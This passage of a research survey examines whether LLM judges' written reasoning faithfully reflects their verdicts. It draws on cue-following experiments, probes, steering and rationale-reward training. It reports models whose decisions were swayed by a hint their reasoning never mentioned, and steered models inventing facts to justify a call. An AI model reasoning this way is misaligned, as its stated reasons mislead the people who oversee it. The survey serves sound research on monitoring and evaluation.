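A judge's reasoning can leave out a cue that influenced its verdict without saying anything false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers who measure whether reasoning mentions a cue confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Reasoning is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. A network's computation is spread over many components, so any short written explanation has to leave most of it out, possibly including the cue.

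Zaman and Srivastava tested models on multiple-choice questions rather than on judging. They added a hint to each question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a particular option, and kept the cases where the model switched to that option. In at least 80% of these cases, three small models reasoned their way to the new answer without mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava then ran further tests on the cases where the hint wasn't mentioned.

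One test replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis. If the answer then changed, the model had depended on its reasoning, even if that reasoning left something out. The answer changed in more than 20% of the silent cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for the small models. These results support the claim that incomplete reasoning can still affect the answer, although in most settings most answers stayed the same.

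A second test sampled the reasoning many times and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, the chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 samples when the hint came from the professor. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that single samples are incomplete. But if each sample mentioned the hint independently with probability q, a q of about 13% would be enough to reach 90%, since the chance of at least one mention is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁶. A reader who saw one rationale would then find no mention of the hint about 87% of the time. For hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention in the small models.

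The third test, causal mediation analysis, bears most directly on whether the reasoning did any work. It separates the part of a hint's influence that passes through the written reasoning from the part that bypasses it. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted option, given a version of the question and a piece of reasoning. Then

direct effect = p(with hint, ordinary reasoning) − p(no hint, ordinary reasoning)

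indirect effect = p(no hint, reasoning written under the hint) − p(no hint, ordinary reasoning).

Suppose the hinted option has a probability of 0.1 with no hint and ordinary reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the ordinary reasoning raises it to 0.3, a direct effect of 0.2. Removing the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote when it had the hint gives 0.4, an indirect effect of 0.3. When Zaman and Srivastava tested the professor's hint, they selected only reasoning that never mentioned the professor. The indirect effect was still significantly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, so the reasoning influenced the answer.

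So written reasoning is relevant, but reading it is still an unreliable way to find biases. The hint influenced the answer through ordinary-looking arguments for the hinted option. Similarly, a judge that sees a date label could find more to praise in the newer answer, then base its verdict on that praise. The date would then have decided the verdict even if all the praise was accurate.

Given this objection, a low acknowledgment rate combined with a large verdict shift still shows that readers cannot detect the cue from the rationale, but it does not show that the stated reasons played no part in the verdict. In the 30 or so pairs where GPT-4o seems to have followed the date, both answers may have had the merits it described, and the label may have tipped a close decision. The mediation result cannot apply to *The Silent Judge* or its successor, because a reason written after the verdict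 cannot affect it.

Acknowledgments are also hard to count. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to check whether the reasoning mentioned a hint. In their own validation, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These error rates imply about 1.16 real mentions for every reported one, so the total is nearly right, but the classification of any single case is unreliable. They repeated the ellipsis test on cases in which no word of the hint appeared, and their findings held.

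### Answers that a model settles before it reasons

A rationale written before the verdict could still be a justification for a decision the model has already made. Researchers have looked for such early decisions in the model's activations immediately before the reasoning begins.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, sport, social behaviour and logical deduction. For each model and task, they averaged the activations that preceded "yes" answers and those that preceded "no" answers, and used the difference as a probe. Given two new questions, one that the model went on to answer "yes" and one that it went on to answer "no", the probe usually ranked the pair correctly more than 90% of the time.

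Logical deduction was the exception, at 69 to 88%, and was also the task where written reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.6% on logical deduction when it reasoned in writing, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. The models apparently settled on an answer early when one pass through the network was enough to find it, and worked it out in writing when it wasn't.

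Models could reach an answer early and still change it when given bad reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When the researchers instead replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, the models changed 52 to 78% of their answers on anachronisms, even though they had not needed their own reasoning to answer these questions.

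Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction found by the probe affects the answer by adding it to the models' activations during the reasoning. This steering changed many answers, more than adding a random direction of the same size did. It often changed the reasoning too. When one model was steered towards calling a sentence about sport plausible, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and the wrong answer followed from that. In other cases the reasoning stayed sound but the answer contradicted it. For example, one model correctly reasoned that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest.

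The researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote its final answer, so part of this effect may come from pushing the model directly towards the word "yes" or "no" rather than changing its judgement. A language model classified the steered reasoning in a sample of 200 cases and labelled 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, so steering evidently often damaged the reasoning instead of redirecting it.

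*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that the decisions of two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, could often be predicted before they began reasoning. The models had to decide whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service, in response to a request. Before the first word of reasoning, the best probes ranked a case where the model would call a tool above one where it wouldn't more than 90% of the time on both benchmarks. The decision read at this point matched the one read at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases. Reasoning may have changed the decision in some of the others.

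When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models at the strongest setting, between 11% and 79% of decisions changed, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. A steering vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a children's song, but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it noted the same mismatch in its reasoning but concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Two language models classified Qwen3-4B's reasoning in cases from this benchmark where steering had changed its decision to calling a tool. They agreed on the classification in 58 cases, and in 53 of those both found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to support the call.

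Cox and colleagues had almost no success in steering a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, and suggest that such models depend more on what they write. Another possible explanation is that their steering technique didn't suit the model. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering experiments because its architecture, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, needs a different technique.

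All these experiments tested question answering and tool use, not judging. A judge has to compare two responses that may be long, and it is unclear how much of that comparison it completes while reading them. If the results on logical deduction carry over to judging, a judge would settle on a verdict early for pairs it can assess in one pass and later for pairs where it must solve a problem. That would fit the finding that reasoning raises accuracy most on problems with checkable answers.

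To test this on a judge, researchers could train a probe on its activations after it has read both responses but before it starts to write. The probe would have to predict the judge's own verdict, which may differ from human preference. If it succeeded, researchers could swap a date label or the order of the responses and see whether the predicted verdict changed. They could then steer the judge along the probe's direction to see whether it invents faults in the response it is being pushed to reject.

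In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on judges, changing the evidence instead of the activations. They made small edits to one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point about it, for instance by making a claim about the response false, and checked whether the judge's rationale changed accordingly. Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment of the edited point 64.5% of the time and repeated a claim that the edit had made false in 34.0% of cases. Qwen3-8B updated its assessment 87.2% of the time but still repeated outdated claims in 30.5% of cases.

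If a judge criticises a fault that is no longer in the text, the criticism cannot have come from a careful reading. But a judge could describe the edited response accurately and still base its verdict on length. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses do not establish whether rationales reflect how the judge reached its decision.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Developers usually train a generative reward model by rewarding correct verdicts, regardless of the reasons given before them. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also reward the reasons. They start from preference data in which experts explained their choices, and use a language model to break each explanation into separate, specific points. The judge lists its own reasons before its verdict, and another language model matches them one to one with the experts' points.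 A judge's rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' points that it recovers.

The best of 19 leading models recovered only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The paper calls this deceptive alignment, a term that normally refers to a model that hides its real goals. "Right for the wrong reasons" is a better description, because these measurements don't indicate any attempt to deceive.

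Wang and colleagues train the judge on the product of two rewards. The outcome reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The rationale reward is the average precision of the judge's list of reasons, a measure borrowed from search engine evaluation. For each reason that matches one of the experts' points, they calculate the share of reasons up to and including that one that match. They then add up these shares and divide by the number of expert points.

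In one case, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress and a limit of 100 characters. Experts preferred response B. They noted that response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and ran over 100 characters, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. The judge o3-mini also preferred B, but because B labelled its advertisements as under 100 characters, used an emoji and separated its options clearly. It relied on B's heading for the length instead of counting. It matched none of the experts' four points, so its reward would be 1 × 0 = 0.

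The judge o3 reached the same verdict and matched three of the points. How much that would earn depends on where the matching reasons stand in the list:

| Reasons listed before the correct verdict | Combined reward | Reward for the verdict alone |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in places 1, 2 and 3 | (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75 | 1 |
| Matches in places 3, 4 and 5 | (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 ≈ 0.36 | 1 |
| One match, in place 3 | (1/3)/4 ≈ 0.08 | 1 |
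| No matches | 0 | 1 |

A wrong verdict receives no reward under either scheme. The combined reward therefore distinguishes between judges that score the same under the ordinary reward, and it encourages judges to put the decisive points first. However, a valid reason that the experts did not mention receives no credit, and if it comes early, it lowers the credit for the reasons after it.

Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1%, while the combined reward raised it to 37.2%. Wang and colleagues also had a language model label common flaws in the judge's reasons. Training on verdicts alone increased the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other from 17.8% to 62.0%, and the combined reward reduced it to almost zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. That is plausible,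 but a judge that compares the responses internally could produce the same reasons if it has learned that writing out the comparison earns no extra reward.

Judges that gave better reasons also gave more accurate verdicts. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge was 70.0% accurate on JudgeBench after training on verdicts and 79.1% accurate after training with the combined reward. On RM-Bench, the corresponding figures were 83.6% and 86.7%. The RM-Bench total combines easy and hard comparisons, so we can't tell from it whether the judge relied less on style.

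When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. This shows that training can improve a judge's stated reasons without making its verdict follow from them. Multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict discourages such mismatches only indirectly, because a judge that picked the right response by its length and recited the right reasons would still earn the full reward.

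Sun and colleagues' training method, DECERT, addresses the link between reasons and verdict more directly and needs no expert explanations. It scores a rationale on three properties. Soundness measures whether the response supports each claim and whether each inference follows from earlier claims. A conclusion drawn from a false observation therefore loses its credit too. Coverage measures whether the rationale addresses the important differences, which a language model lists without seeing the rationale. Decision support measures whether the claims that survive checking justify the verdict, even if every criterion they leave open is resolved as unfavourably as possible. The overall quality, Q, is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a zero on any property makes Q zero.

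DECERT then ranks several judgements of the same pair by (O + λQ)/(1 + λ), where O is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a correct verdict with worthless reasons scores 0.67 and a wrong verdict with perfect reasons scores 0.33. Correct verdicts always rank higher than wrong ones, whereas Wang and colleagues' product gives both examples zero. The reasons matter most when every sampled judgement has the correct verdict. A judge trained on verdicts alone learns nothing from such a group, but DECERT trains the judge to prefer the best-supported rationale to the worst-supported one. About 3,000 of its 8,000 training pairs were of this kind.

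On held-out preference data, DECERT raised position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. The gain was 14.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B (from 45.2% to 60.0%) and 9.3 points for Qwen3-8B (from 53.6% to 62.9%). DECERT's training did not explicitly reward consistency between the two orders.

Those gains are relative to the original models, so they include the benefit of any training on this kind of data. A fairer comparison is with judges trained on the same data using only verdicts as the signal. On JudgeBench, DECERT beat those judges in position-consistent accuracy by 3.5 points for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen.

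DECERT also made rationales follow the text more closely. In the test with edited responses, the share of Llama's rationales that repeated an outdated claim fell from 34.0% to 11.1%, and Qwen's from 30.5% to 7.3%. These results don't show whether the verdicts now depend on the better rationales. Repeating the date-label experiment on a judge before and after this training could test this. If the rationales had come to control the verdict, the verdict shift rate should fall. A rise in the acknowledgment rate alone would show only that the judge mentioned the labels more often, which may or may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

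### Rating how analytical a text is

Every method for rewarding reasons needs a way to rate them, and so far the rater has mostly been another language model. That model can make the same mistake o3-mini made with the advertisements, when it accepted a heading about length as proof of length. It can accept line references, numbered comparisons and technical terms in a rationale as proof that the writer checked the work.

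Kahneman4Review, which rates how analytical peer reviews are, raises this problem for reviews written by people. Suppose one reviewer goes through a paper section by section, quotes its equations and objects that it doesn't control for age, when it does. Another writes only two sentences, pointing out that the main result depends on a division by zero. A rating based on how analytical the reviews look would favour the first. To judge whether each reviewer had examined the paper, a rater would have to compare both reviews with the paper itself.

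Researchers could test which of these a rating depends on by editing the first review so that its objection becomes correct, while keeping its length, structure and vocabulary. If the score doesn't change, the rating depends on form. That might be acceptable if "analytical" only describes a way of writing, since a careful reviewer can set out an argument step by step and still be wrong. But it would be a mistake to use such a score to reward a judge's rationales, or as evidence that the reviewer's recommendation was based on the paper's merits.

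## Does a judge that gives the wrong verdict still represent the right one?

Two failures could make a judge rank the long answer about 91 first. The judge's network may never compute that the answer's conclusion is false, or it may compute this but length may influence the verdict more. In the second case, a probe on the judge's activations could identify the better answer even though the verdict is wrong.

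In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for such cases in 64 open-weight models with 0.36 to 405 billion parameters. Most of their results come from 50 LLM judges. The other models are nine scalar reward models and five LLM judges too large for experiments on their internals.

### Probes against verdicts

Mukherjee and Sitaram read each verdict from the judge's logits just before it answers, apparently without written reasoning. On LLMBar's Adversarial pairs, where the more polished answer is the worse one, the verdicts agreed with the human labels 48.3% of the time. Averaging over both answer orders lowered this to 45.6%, because position bias had been pulling the verdicts towards 50% and hiding part of the judges' preference for longer answers. After averaging, 72% of the judges scored below chance on these pairs, although the median judge reached 89% on LLMBar's easier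 pairs.

The researchers then trained two small probes for each judge without changing the judge itself. The lens probe uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. This gives a provisional verdict at every layer, and the probe learns how much weight to give each verdict. The probe has only 41 parameters for a judge with 40 layers. The residual-stream probe uses a 48-number summary of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. The lens probe was right on 75.8% of the Adversarial pairs, and the residual-stream probe on 84.6%.

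The comparison is unequal because the probes learned from human labels on other Adversarial pairs, while the judges did not. The wrong answer in these pairs is usually the longer one, so a probe can do well by choosing the shorter answer, even if the activations contain no information about which answer follows the instruction. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9%, which is better than the lens probe and only 4.7 points below the residual-stream probe.

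Reading verdicts from logits may also misrepresent some judges. Mukherjee and Sitaram later found that one of them, Mistral-Small-24B, had given its answer in the expected format only 0.3% of the time before they fine-tuned it. Villuri and colleagues' results suggest that this matters less on LLMBar, where Qwen3-8B always began with a verdict, than on JudgeBench.

### What remains after removing length

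To remove the influence of length, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features of the answers, including length, position, lists, headings and bold text. They fitted a regression to predict each of the probe's inputs from these features, then gave the probe only the difference between the actual and predicted values. If the regression predicts 1.0 from an answer's length and formatting and the actual value is 1.2, the probe receives 0.2.

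Removing the nine measured surface features lowered the residual-stream probe's accuracy from 84.6% to 68.6% and the lens probe's from 75.8% to 61.0%. When trained on randomly shuffled labels, the two probes scored 50.7% and 50.0%, respectively. The probe beat this control for all 50 judges. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the averaged verdict scored 48.2%. The activations therefore contain information about the human label beyond the nine surface features, but much less than 84.6% suggests.

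Some information about length could survive the regression, because a linear regression removes only straight-line relationships. Suppose an activation is +1 when the first answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, and the length differences in four pairs are 300, 10, −10 and −300 words. The best straight line has a slope of about 0.0034 per word and leaves remainders of about −0.03, 0.97, −0.97 and 0.03, so the probe could still detect which answer is longer when the difference is small. But the result on length-balanced pairs makes it unlikely that leftover length information explains everything that remained.

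Unmeasured features are a more serious problem, especially the identity of the writer. In 134 of the 319 Adversarial pairs, a weaker model wrote the right answer and a stronger one wrote the wrong answer, so a probe could score well by recognising the weaker model's vocabulary or typical mistakes. Zeng and colleagues' difficulty filter probably also favoured pairs with strong differences in style.

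Researchers could check for this by hiding the instruction from the judge and retraining the probe. Without seeing the instruction, a judge can rarely tell which of two answers follows it, so a probe that still scored well above chance would mostly be detecting style.

Another solution is to train the probe on ordinary pairs and test it on conflict pairs, so it cannot learn from the labels that polish is a bad sign. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, had already done this on LLMBar. They gave the model each comparison twice, once ending with a statement that Choice 1 is better and once with a statement that Choice 2 is. They then subtracted one set of activations from the other. This cancels out whatever the two prompts share, including the text of both answers, so the difference should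 mostly reflect how well each statement fits what the model has computed about the answers.

On Llama 3.1 70B, these probes became less accurate on the misleading pairs, but they lost much less accuracy than ordinary prompting did on every subset except one. Results on four smaller models were broadly similar. These results are better evidence than Mukherjee and Sitaram's headline figure for the claim that activations can contain a preference for the right answer when the verdict favours the wrong one.

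Maiya and colleagues also built probes without labels. They found the direction along which the differences in activations varied most and used it to classify the pairs. These probes agreed with people better than prompting did in every case except the smallest Qwen 2.5 model. Someone still has to determine which end of the direction means "better", but this takes much less information than a full set of labels.

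The unlabelled probes also worked on new tasks. When Maiya and colleagues built them on one dataset and tested them on five others, the scores were almost the same whichever dataset they had built them on. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes transferred badly. Moving a probe from LLMBar to RewardBench 2 lowered its accuracy by 29 points, and when probes were trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth, they beat the judge's verdict in only one of eight cases. Much of what those probes learned was evidently specific to one benchmark. However, none of Maiya and colleagues' six datasets deliberately set polish against quality, so their transfer test was probably easier.

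### Predicting the gain from length

Mukherjee and Sitaram propose a surface-confound score to predict when a probe is worth training. It is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the lengths of the two answers and learns from a small labelled sample. A score near 0.5 means that length says nothing about which answer people preferred. They computed the score for eight benchmarks and compared it with the lens probe's gain over the verdict in a single answer order:

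| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders averaged | Lens probe | Gain over one order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 22.0 |
| LLMBar Adversarial | 0.80 | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 27.5 |
| RewardBench (easy) | 0.77 | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 17.8 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 11.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 5.7 |
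| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 2.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 5.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 1.2 |

The correlation compares the order of the benchmarks on the two measures. Four benchmarks differ by one place and PKU-SafeRLHF by two, so the squared differences add up to 8, and the rank correlation is

1 − (6 × 8)/(8 × (8² − 1)) ≈ 0.90.

With only eight benchmarks, one outlier could distort the correlation, but it stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 whichever benchmark the researchers left out. The scores from one run also predicted the gains in a second run, with a correlation of 0.95. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest training a probe when the score is above about 0.75 and otherwise averaging the verdicts over both orders. This is sensible because averaging needs no labels, and on the bottom four benchmarks it either beats the probe or comes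 within two points of it.

But length could explain the correlation without any hidden knowledge of quality. Activations contain information about length, so a probe can gain by using length wherever it predicts the labels the probe was trained on. The length-only classifier beats the single-order verdict by about 34 points on RewardBench 2 and 32 on LLMBar, but does worse than the verdict on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. The score would therefore predict the gain fairly well even if the probes detected only length. A better test would correlate the score with the gain that remains after removing the surface features.

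On RewardBench 2, little of the gain may remain once surface features are removed. The nine surface features alone predict 98.0% of its labels. After they were regressed out of the activations, a probe beat its shuffled control by 8.6 points. If that control was near 50%, the probe scored about 59%, well below the averaged verdict's 68.4%. This result may understate what the activations contain, because the regression also removes any assessment of quality that correlates with length. The pairs may also not be typical of the benchmark, since Ravuru and Srivastava found much weaker surface patterns in parts of RewardBench 2.

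Labels can also help a probe just by showing which response should be preferred. *JudgeBreak*, a benchmark of 95 evaluation settings that include creative writing, summarisation and safety, compares probes on Qwen3-32B with reward models and with GPT-5.4 as a judge. The probes averaged 78.1%, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or GPT-5.4 judge. This GPT-5.4 judge was given no examples, and one with an optimised prompt came closer to the probes on some tasks. The probes did best in only 43 of the 95 settings, so their average lead comes from large wins in a minority of them.

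The probes' largest advantage was on creative writing annotated by experts, where they reached 96% and the reward models scored 11 to 15%, far below chance. But reversing a reward model's choices would make it right 85 to 89% of the time, and a handful of labelled pairs would be enough to show that it needed reversing. Perhaps 7 to 11 points of the gap of more than 80 therefore reflect better information about the writing. The rest comes from knowing that these experts disliked what the reward models scored highly. The same applies less strongly to any judge that scores below chance on LLMBar, because reversing an accuracy of 45.6% gives only 54.4%.

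### Where the probe gains nothing

On JudgeBench, the averaged verdict was right 54.5% of the time, the lens probe 54.0% and the residual-stream probe 54.8%. Mukherjee and Sitaram argue that the probes did little better than the verdict because length does not predict the right answer there, so there was no misleading cue to correct for. Another explanation is that a single pass through the network did not compute which answer was right, so the probes could not recover it.

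The two explanations make different predictions about the verdict. If a judge can assess a pair in one pass and no cue misleads it, its verdict should usually be right. On JudgeBench, the verdicts were close to chance, which favours the second explanation. The absence of a misleading cue can explain why the judges did not score below chance, but not why they so rarely scored above it. Subramanian's finding that judges did much better on this benchmark when they reasoned in writing or had a reference answer also favours the second explanation.

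Linear probes can find a usable signal on JudgeBench, as Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) showed in *Will the Judge Flip?* They had four small judges write brief reasoning, then trained probes on the activations immediately before the verdict to predict whether it would change if the answers swapped places. Given one pair whose verdict would flip and one whose verdict would not, the probes picked the one that would flip 62 to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. This was 6 to 11 points better than a prediction from the judge's stated confidence, logits and initial choice and the answers' lengths. The judges were right on 60 to 69% of the stable pairs and on about half of the pairs where the verdict flipped. JudgeBench activations can therefore show that a judge is undecided, even where they don't show which answer is right.

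If one pass is the limit, a probe should be more accurate when it reads the judge's activations after long reasoning. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes on such activations to estimate the probability that the verdict is correct. These estimates matched the judges' actual accuracy better than the judges' stated confidence did on JudgeBench, but mostly worse on RewardBench. The JudgeBench result is only indirect evidence, because a probe could match the average accuracy by giving every verdict the same probability. A direct test would be to repeat Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiment after the judge has written out its full reasoning.

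The averaged verdict and both probes all scored between 55 and 59% on HH-RLHF, but the problem there may be different, because the labels record people's preferences and people disagree. *JudgeBreak* reports that every method stayed near 57% on data where annotators disagreed about quality. If annotators didn't agree on an answer, no probe can recover an agreed answer from the judge's activations.

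Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested judges that score one answer at a time against a rubric. They predicted that a probe would not help these judges, because with no second answer to compare, neither order nor relative length can bias the verdict. They used 80 human scores from each of two benchmarks in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha, and the probe did not help. On Samiksha, the average correlation with the human scores was −0.006 for the judges and 0.017 for the probe. On Pariksha, it was 0.013 for the judges and −0.053 for the probe.

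This result only weakly supports their account, because the judges' own scores were unrelated to the human scores. If the judges' scores had been reliable because no cue distorted them, they should have agreed with the human scores at least moderately. A more natural explanation is that these judges, many of them small, could not assess answers in languages such as Kannada and Malayalam as the human raters did.

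*Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports the opposite result on other single-answer benchmarks. Combining the logits for each possible score across many layers, instead of using only the last layer, improved agreement with human scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) similarly derives ratings from token probabilities and from probes. Mukherjee and Sitaram reconcile these findings with their own by proposing that internal signals help whenever the output stage introduces errors. Such errors can come from surface cues or from badly calibrated score probabilities, but the surface-confound score can detect only those from surface cues.

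### Changing the verdict from inside

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested where the verdict forms in 41 of the judges. They ran each pair in both answer orders, copied the activations at the final position from one run into the other, let the network finish, and checked whether the verdict changed. They repeated this at ten depths. Copying at the last layer transfers the verdict almost automatically because only the output step remains, so the earliest depth at which copying changes the verdict on most pairs is more informative.

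Copying took effect at a median of 58% of the way through the network, or around layer 23 in a judge with 40 layers. The logit lens did not show the final verdict until 91%, or around layer 36. Copying took effect before the lens showed the verdict in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. The middle layers therefore hold information that determines the verdict, in a form that later layers can use but the untrained lens can't decode. The exact depths are uncertain because the researchers used only 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

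They also traced part of the judges' position bias to a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Removing the most influential heads reduced the bias by 33 to 54%, while removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing heads they had chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias on others by 51%.

They removed the subspace of the activations (a small set of directions) that represents length. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight bias the other way, but the judges' agreement with human labels did not change. If a preference for length had simply been overriding a correct assessment, removing it should have produced more correct verdicts, at least on conflict pairs. Other cues, such as a polished tone, may still have led the judges to the wrong answer, or the information that the probes find may have little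 connection to the output.

These experiments also showed that direct logit attribution, a popular shortcut, can be misleading. It estimates a component's importance from what the component adds directly to the verdict's logits. Its rankings had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effects of removing components. It misses the part of the biased effect that passed through other components before reaching the output, which was about 82% of the total.

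### Whether the judge uses the information

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims:

- Information about the human preference can be decoded from a judge's activations.
- Changing the activations changes the verdict.
- The judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict.

Their probes support the first claim and their interventions support the second, but together they don't establish the third, because a judge's activations hold many kinds of information at once. When a judge compares the two answers about 91, its activations might represent both that the long answer is longer and that its conclusion is false, while only the length affects the verdict. Copying all the activations from another run changes both representations, so it can't show which one affected the verdict. The more selective interventions removed position and length biases, not the preference signal that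 the probes had found. The depth at which copying first changed a judge's verdict was also almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how much that judge gained from a probe.

Maiya and colleagues came closer to testing the third claim. They took the direction p that their probe used and removed it from the activations x at the last token, after every layer:

x′ = x − ((x · p)/(p · p)) p.

The new activations have no component along p, so a probe that reads this direction finds nothing. If the judge relied on the same direction, its verdicts should have become much worse, but the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) changed by at most 0.03 across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on MT-Bench. Maiya and colleagues regard this as evidence that the judge does not use the direction the probe found.

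The judge may still use the same information in another form, because several directions can carry it and removing one may leave the others intact. Maiya and colleagues also trained their probes on activations at the word that names the chosen answer, which the prompt had already supplied, whereas a judge has to reach its verdict before that word. The directions that represent whether a stated choice fits may therefore differ from those that produce the choice.

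### Using the recovered signal

A probe can be useful even if the judge never uses the signal the probe reads. Mukherjee and Sitaram gave a lens probe 256 human labels and tested it with six judges on four benchmarks. It averaged 68.2%, compared with 61.7% for a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position, 60.0% for verdicts averaged over both orders, and 58.1% for a majority vote of five sampled verdicts. The probe's advantage came entirely from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where length predicts the labels. It did no better than the other methods on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena.

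Retraining the judge can improve its accuracy more than training a probe on the same labels. Across four judges and three benchmarks, LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 72.4%, while the probe reached 63.4%. But fine-tuning all the weights of Mistral-Small-24B was less accurate than the probe (65.9% against 75.3%), mostly because accuracy on safety comparisons fell sharply. The researchers had not tuned that training recipe, so a better one might avoid the problem.

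They also used probes to label training data for another model. They labeled the better answer in a set of LLMBar pairs in three ways, using a judge's verdicts, a probe on that judge and the human labels, then trained a policy model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version. On 80 test pairs, the policy model preferred the right answer 46.3% of the time when trained on the verdicts, 78.7% when trained on the probe's labels and 82.5% when trained on the human labels. But the test pairs also came from LLMBar's Adversarial set, where always choosing the shorter answer scores about 80%, so the policy model trained on the probe's labels could have reached its score by learning only to prefer shorter answers.

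## Are shallow cues and quality handled by different parts of a judge?

A judge's activations can encode both an answer's length and its correctness, whether or not the same parts of the network process the two. If different parts do, developers could in principle remove the part that responds to length and keep the part that checks correctness. If the same parts process both, making the judge less sensitive to length would probably also make it worse at judging correctness.

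### A two-way test

Researchers need two interventions to show that a judge handles cues and content separately. One must remove a cue's effect while leaving the assessment of content intact, and the other must do the reverse. Neuropsychologists use the same logic with brain-injured patients and call the result a double dissociation. In a judge, the separate parts could be groups of components, such as attention heads, or different directions in the same activations.

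Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 10. Researchers measure how its scores change when an answer gets longer with the same content, and when an answer becomes wrong at the same length. They then repeat both measurements after each intervention. With invented numbers, a clean separation would look like this:

| Intervention | Longer answer, same content | Wrong answer, same length |
|---|---|---|
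| None | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Remove the part that handles length | +0.1 | −2.9 |
| Remove the part that handles content | +0.9 | −0.2 |

The first intervention is not enough, because general damage can look like a selective effect. Suppose the same components handle both length and content, and an intervention halves every difference in score. The bonus for length falls from 1 to 0.5 and the penalty for a wrong answer from 3 to 1.5, but the judge still ranks every pair as before. Researchers who measured bias in points and competence by accuracy would conclude that they had removed half the bias without reducing competence. Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the length subspace and reduced length bias without changing agreement with human labels, but their result addresses only this half of the test.

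### Finding a direction for each cue

*Inside the Unfair Judge* is the most detailed attempt to find where shallow cues act inside a judge. It studies seven cues: a stated source, length, other reviewers' opinions, citations, tone, a claim of careful revision, and the author's identity. The researchers took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks and had six models write the answers. For every cue, they made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer, 63,000 versions in all.

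One question asks where a man was if he lay on soft moss and looked up at the trees. The original answer is option B, on the grounds that moss and trees are typical of a forest. Three unfavourable versions keep the same reasoning and conclusion. One puts "GPT-2:" in front of the answer, another adds a note that only 19% of previous reviewers rated it as high-quality, and a third attributes it to "a known extremist".

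Across the seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B), while favourable cues had much smaller effects. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 5.84 to 4.28 when the note reported poor reviews, and to 5.38 when it reported good ones.

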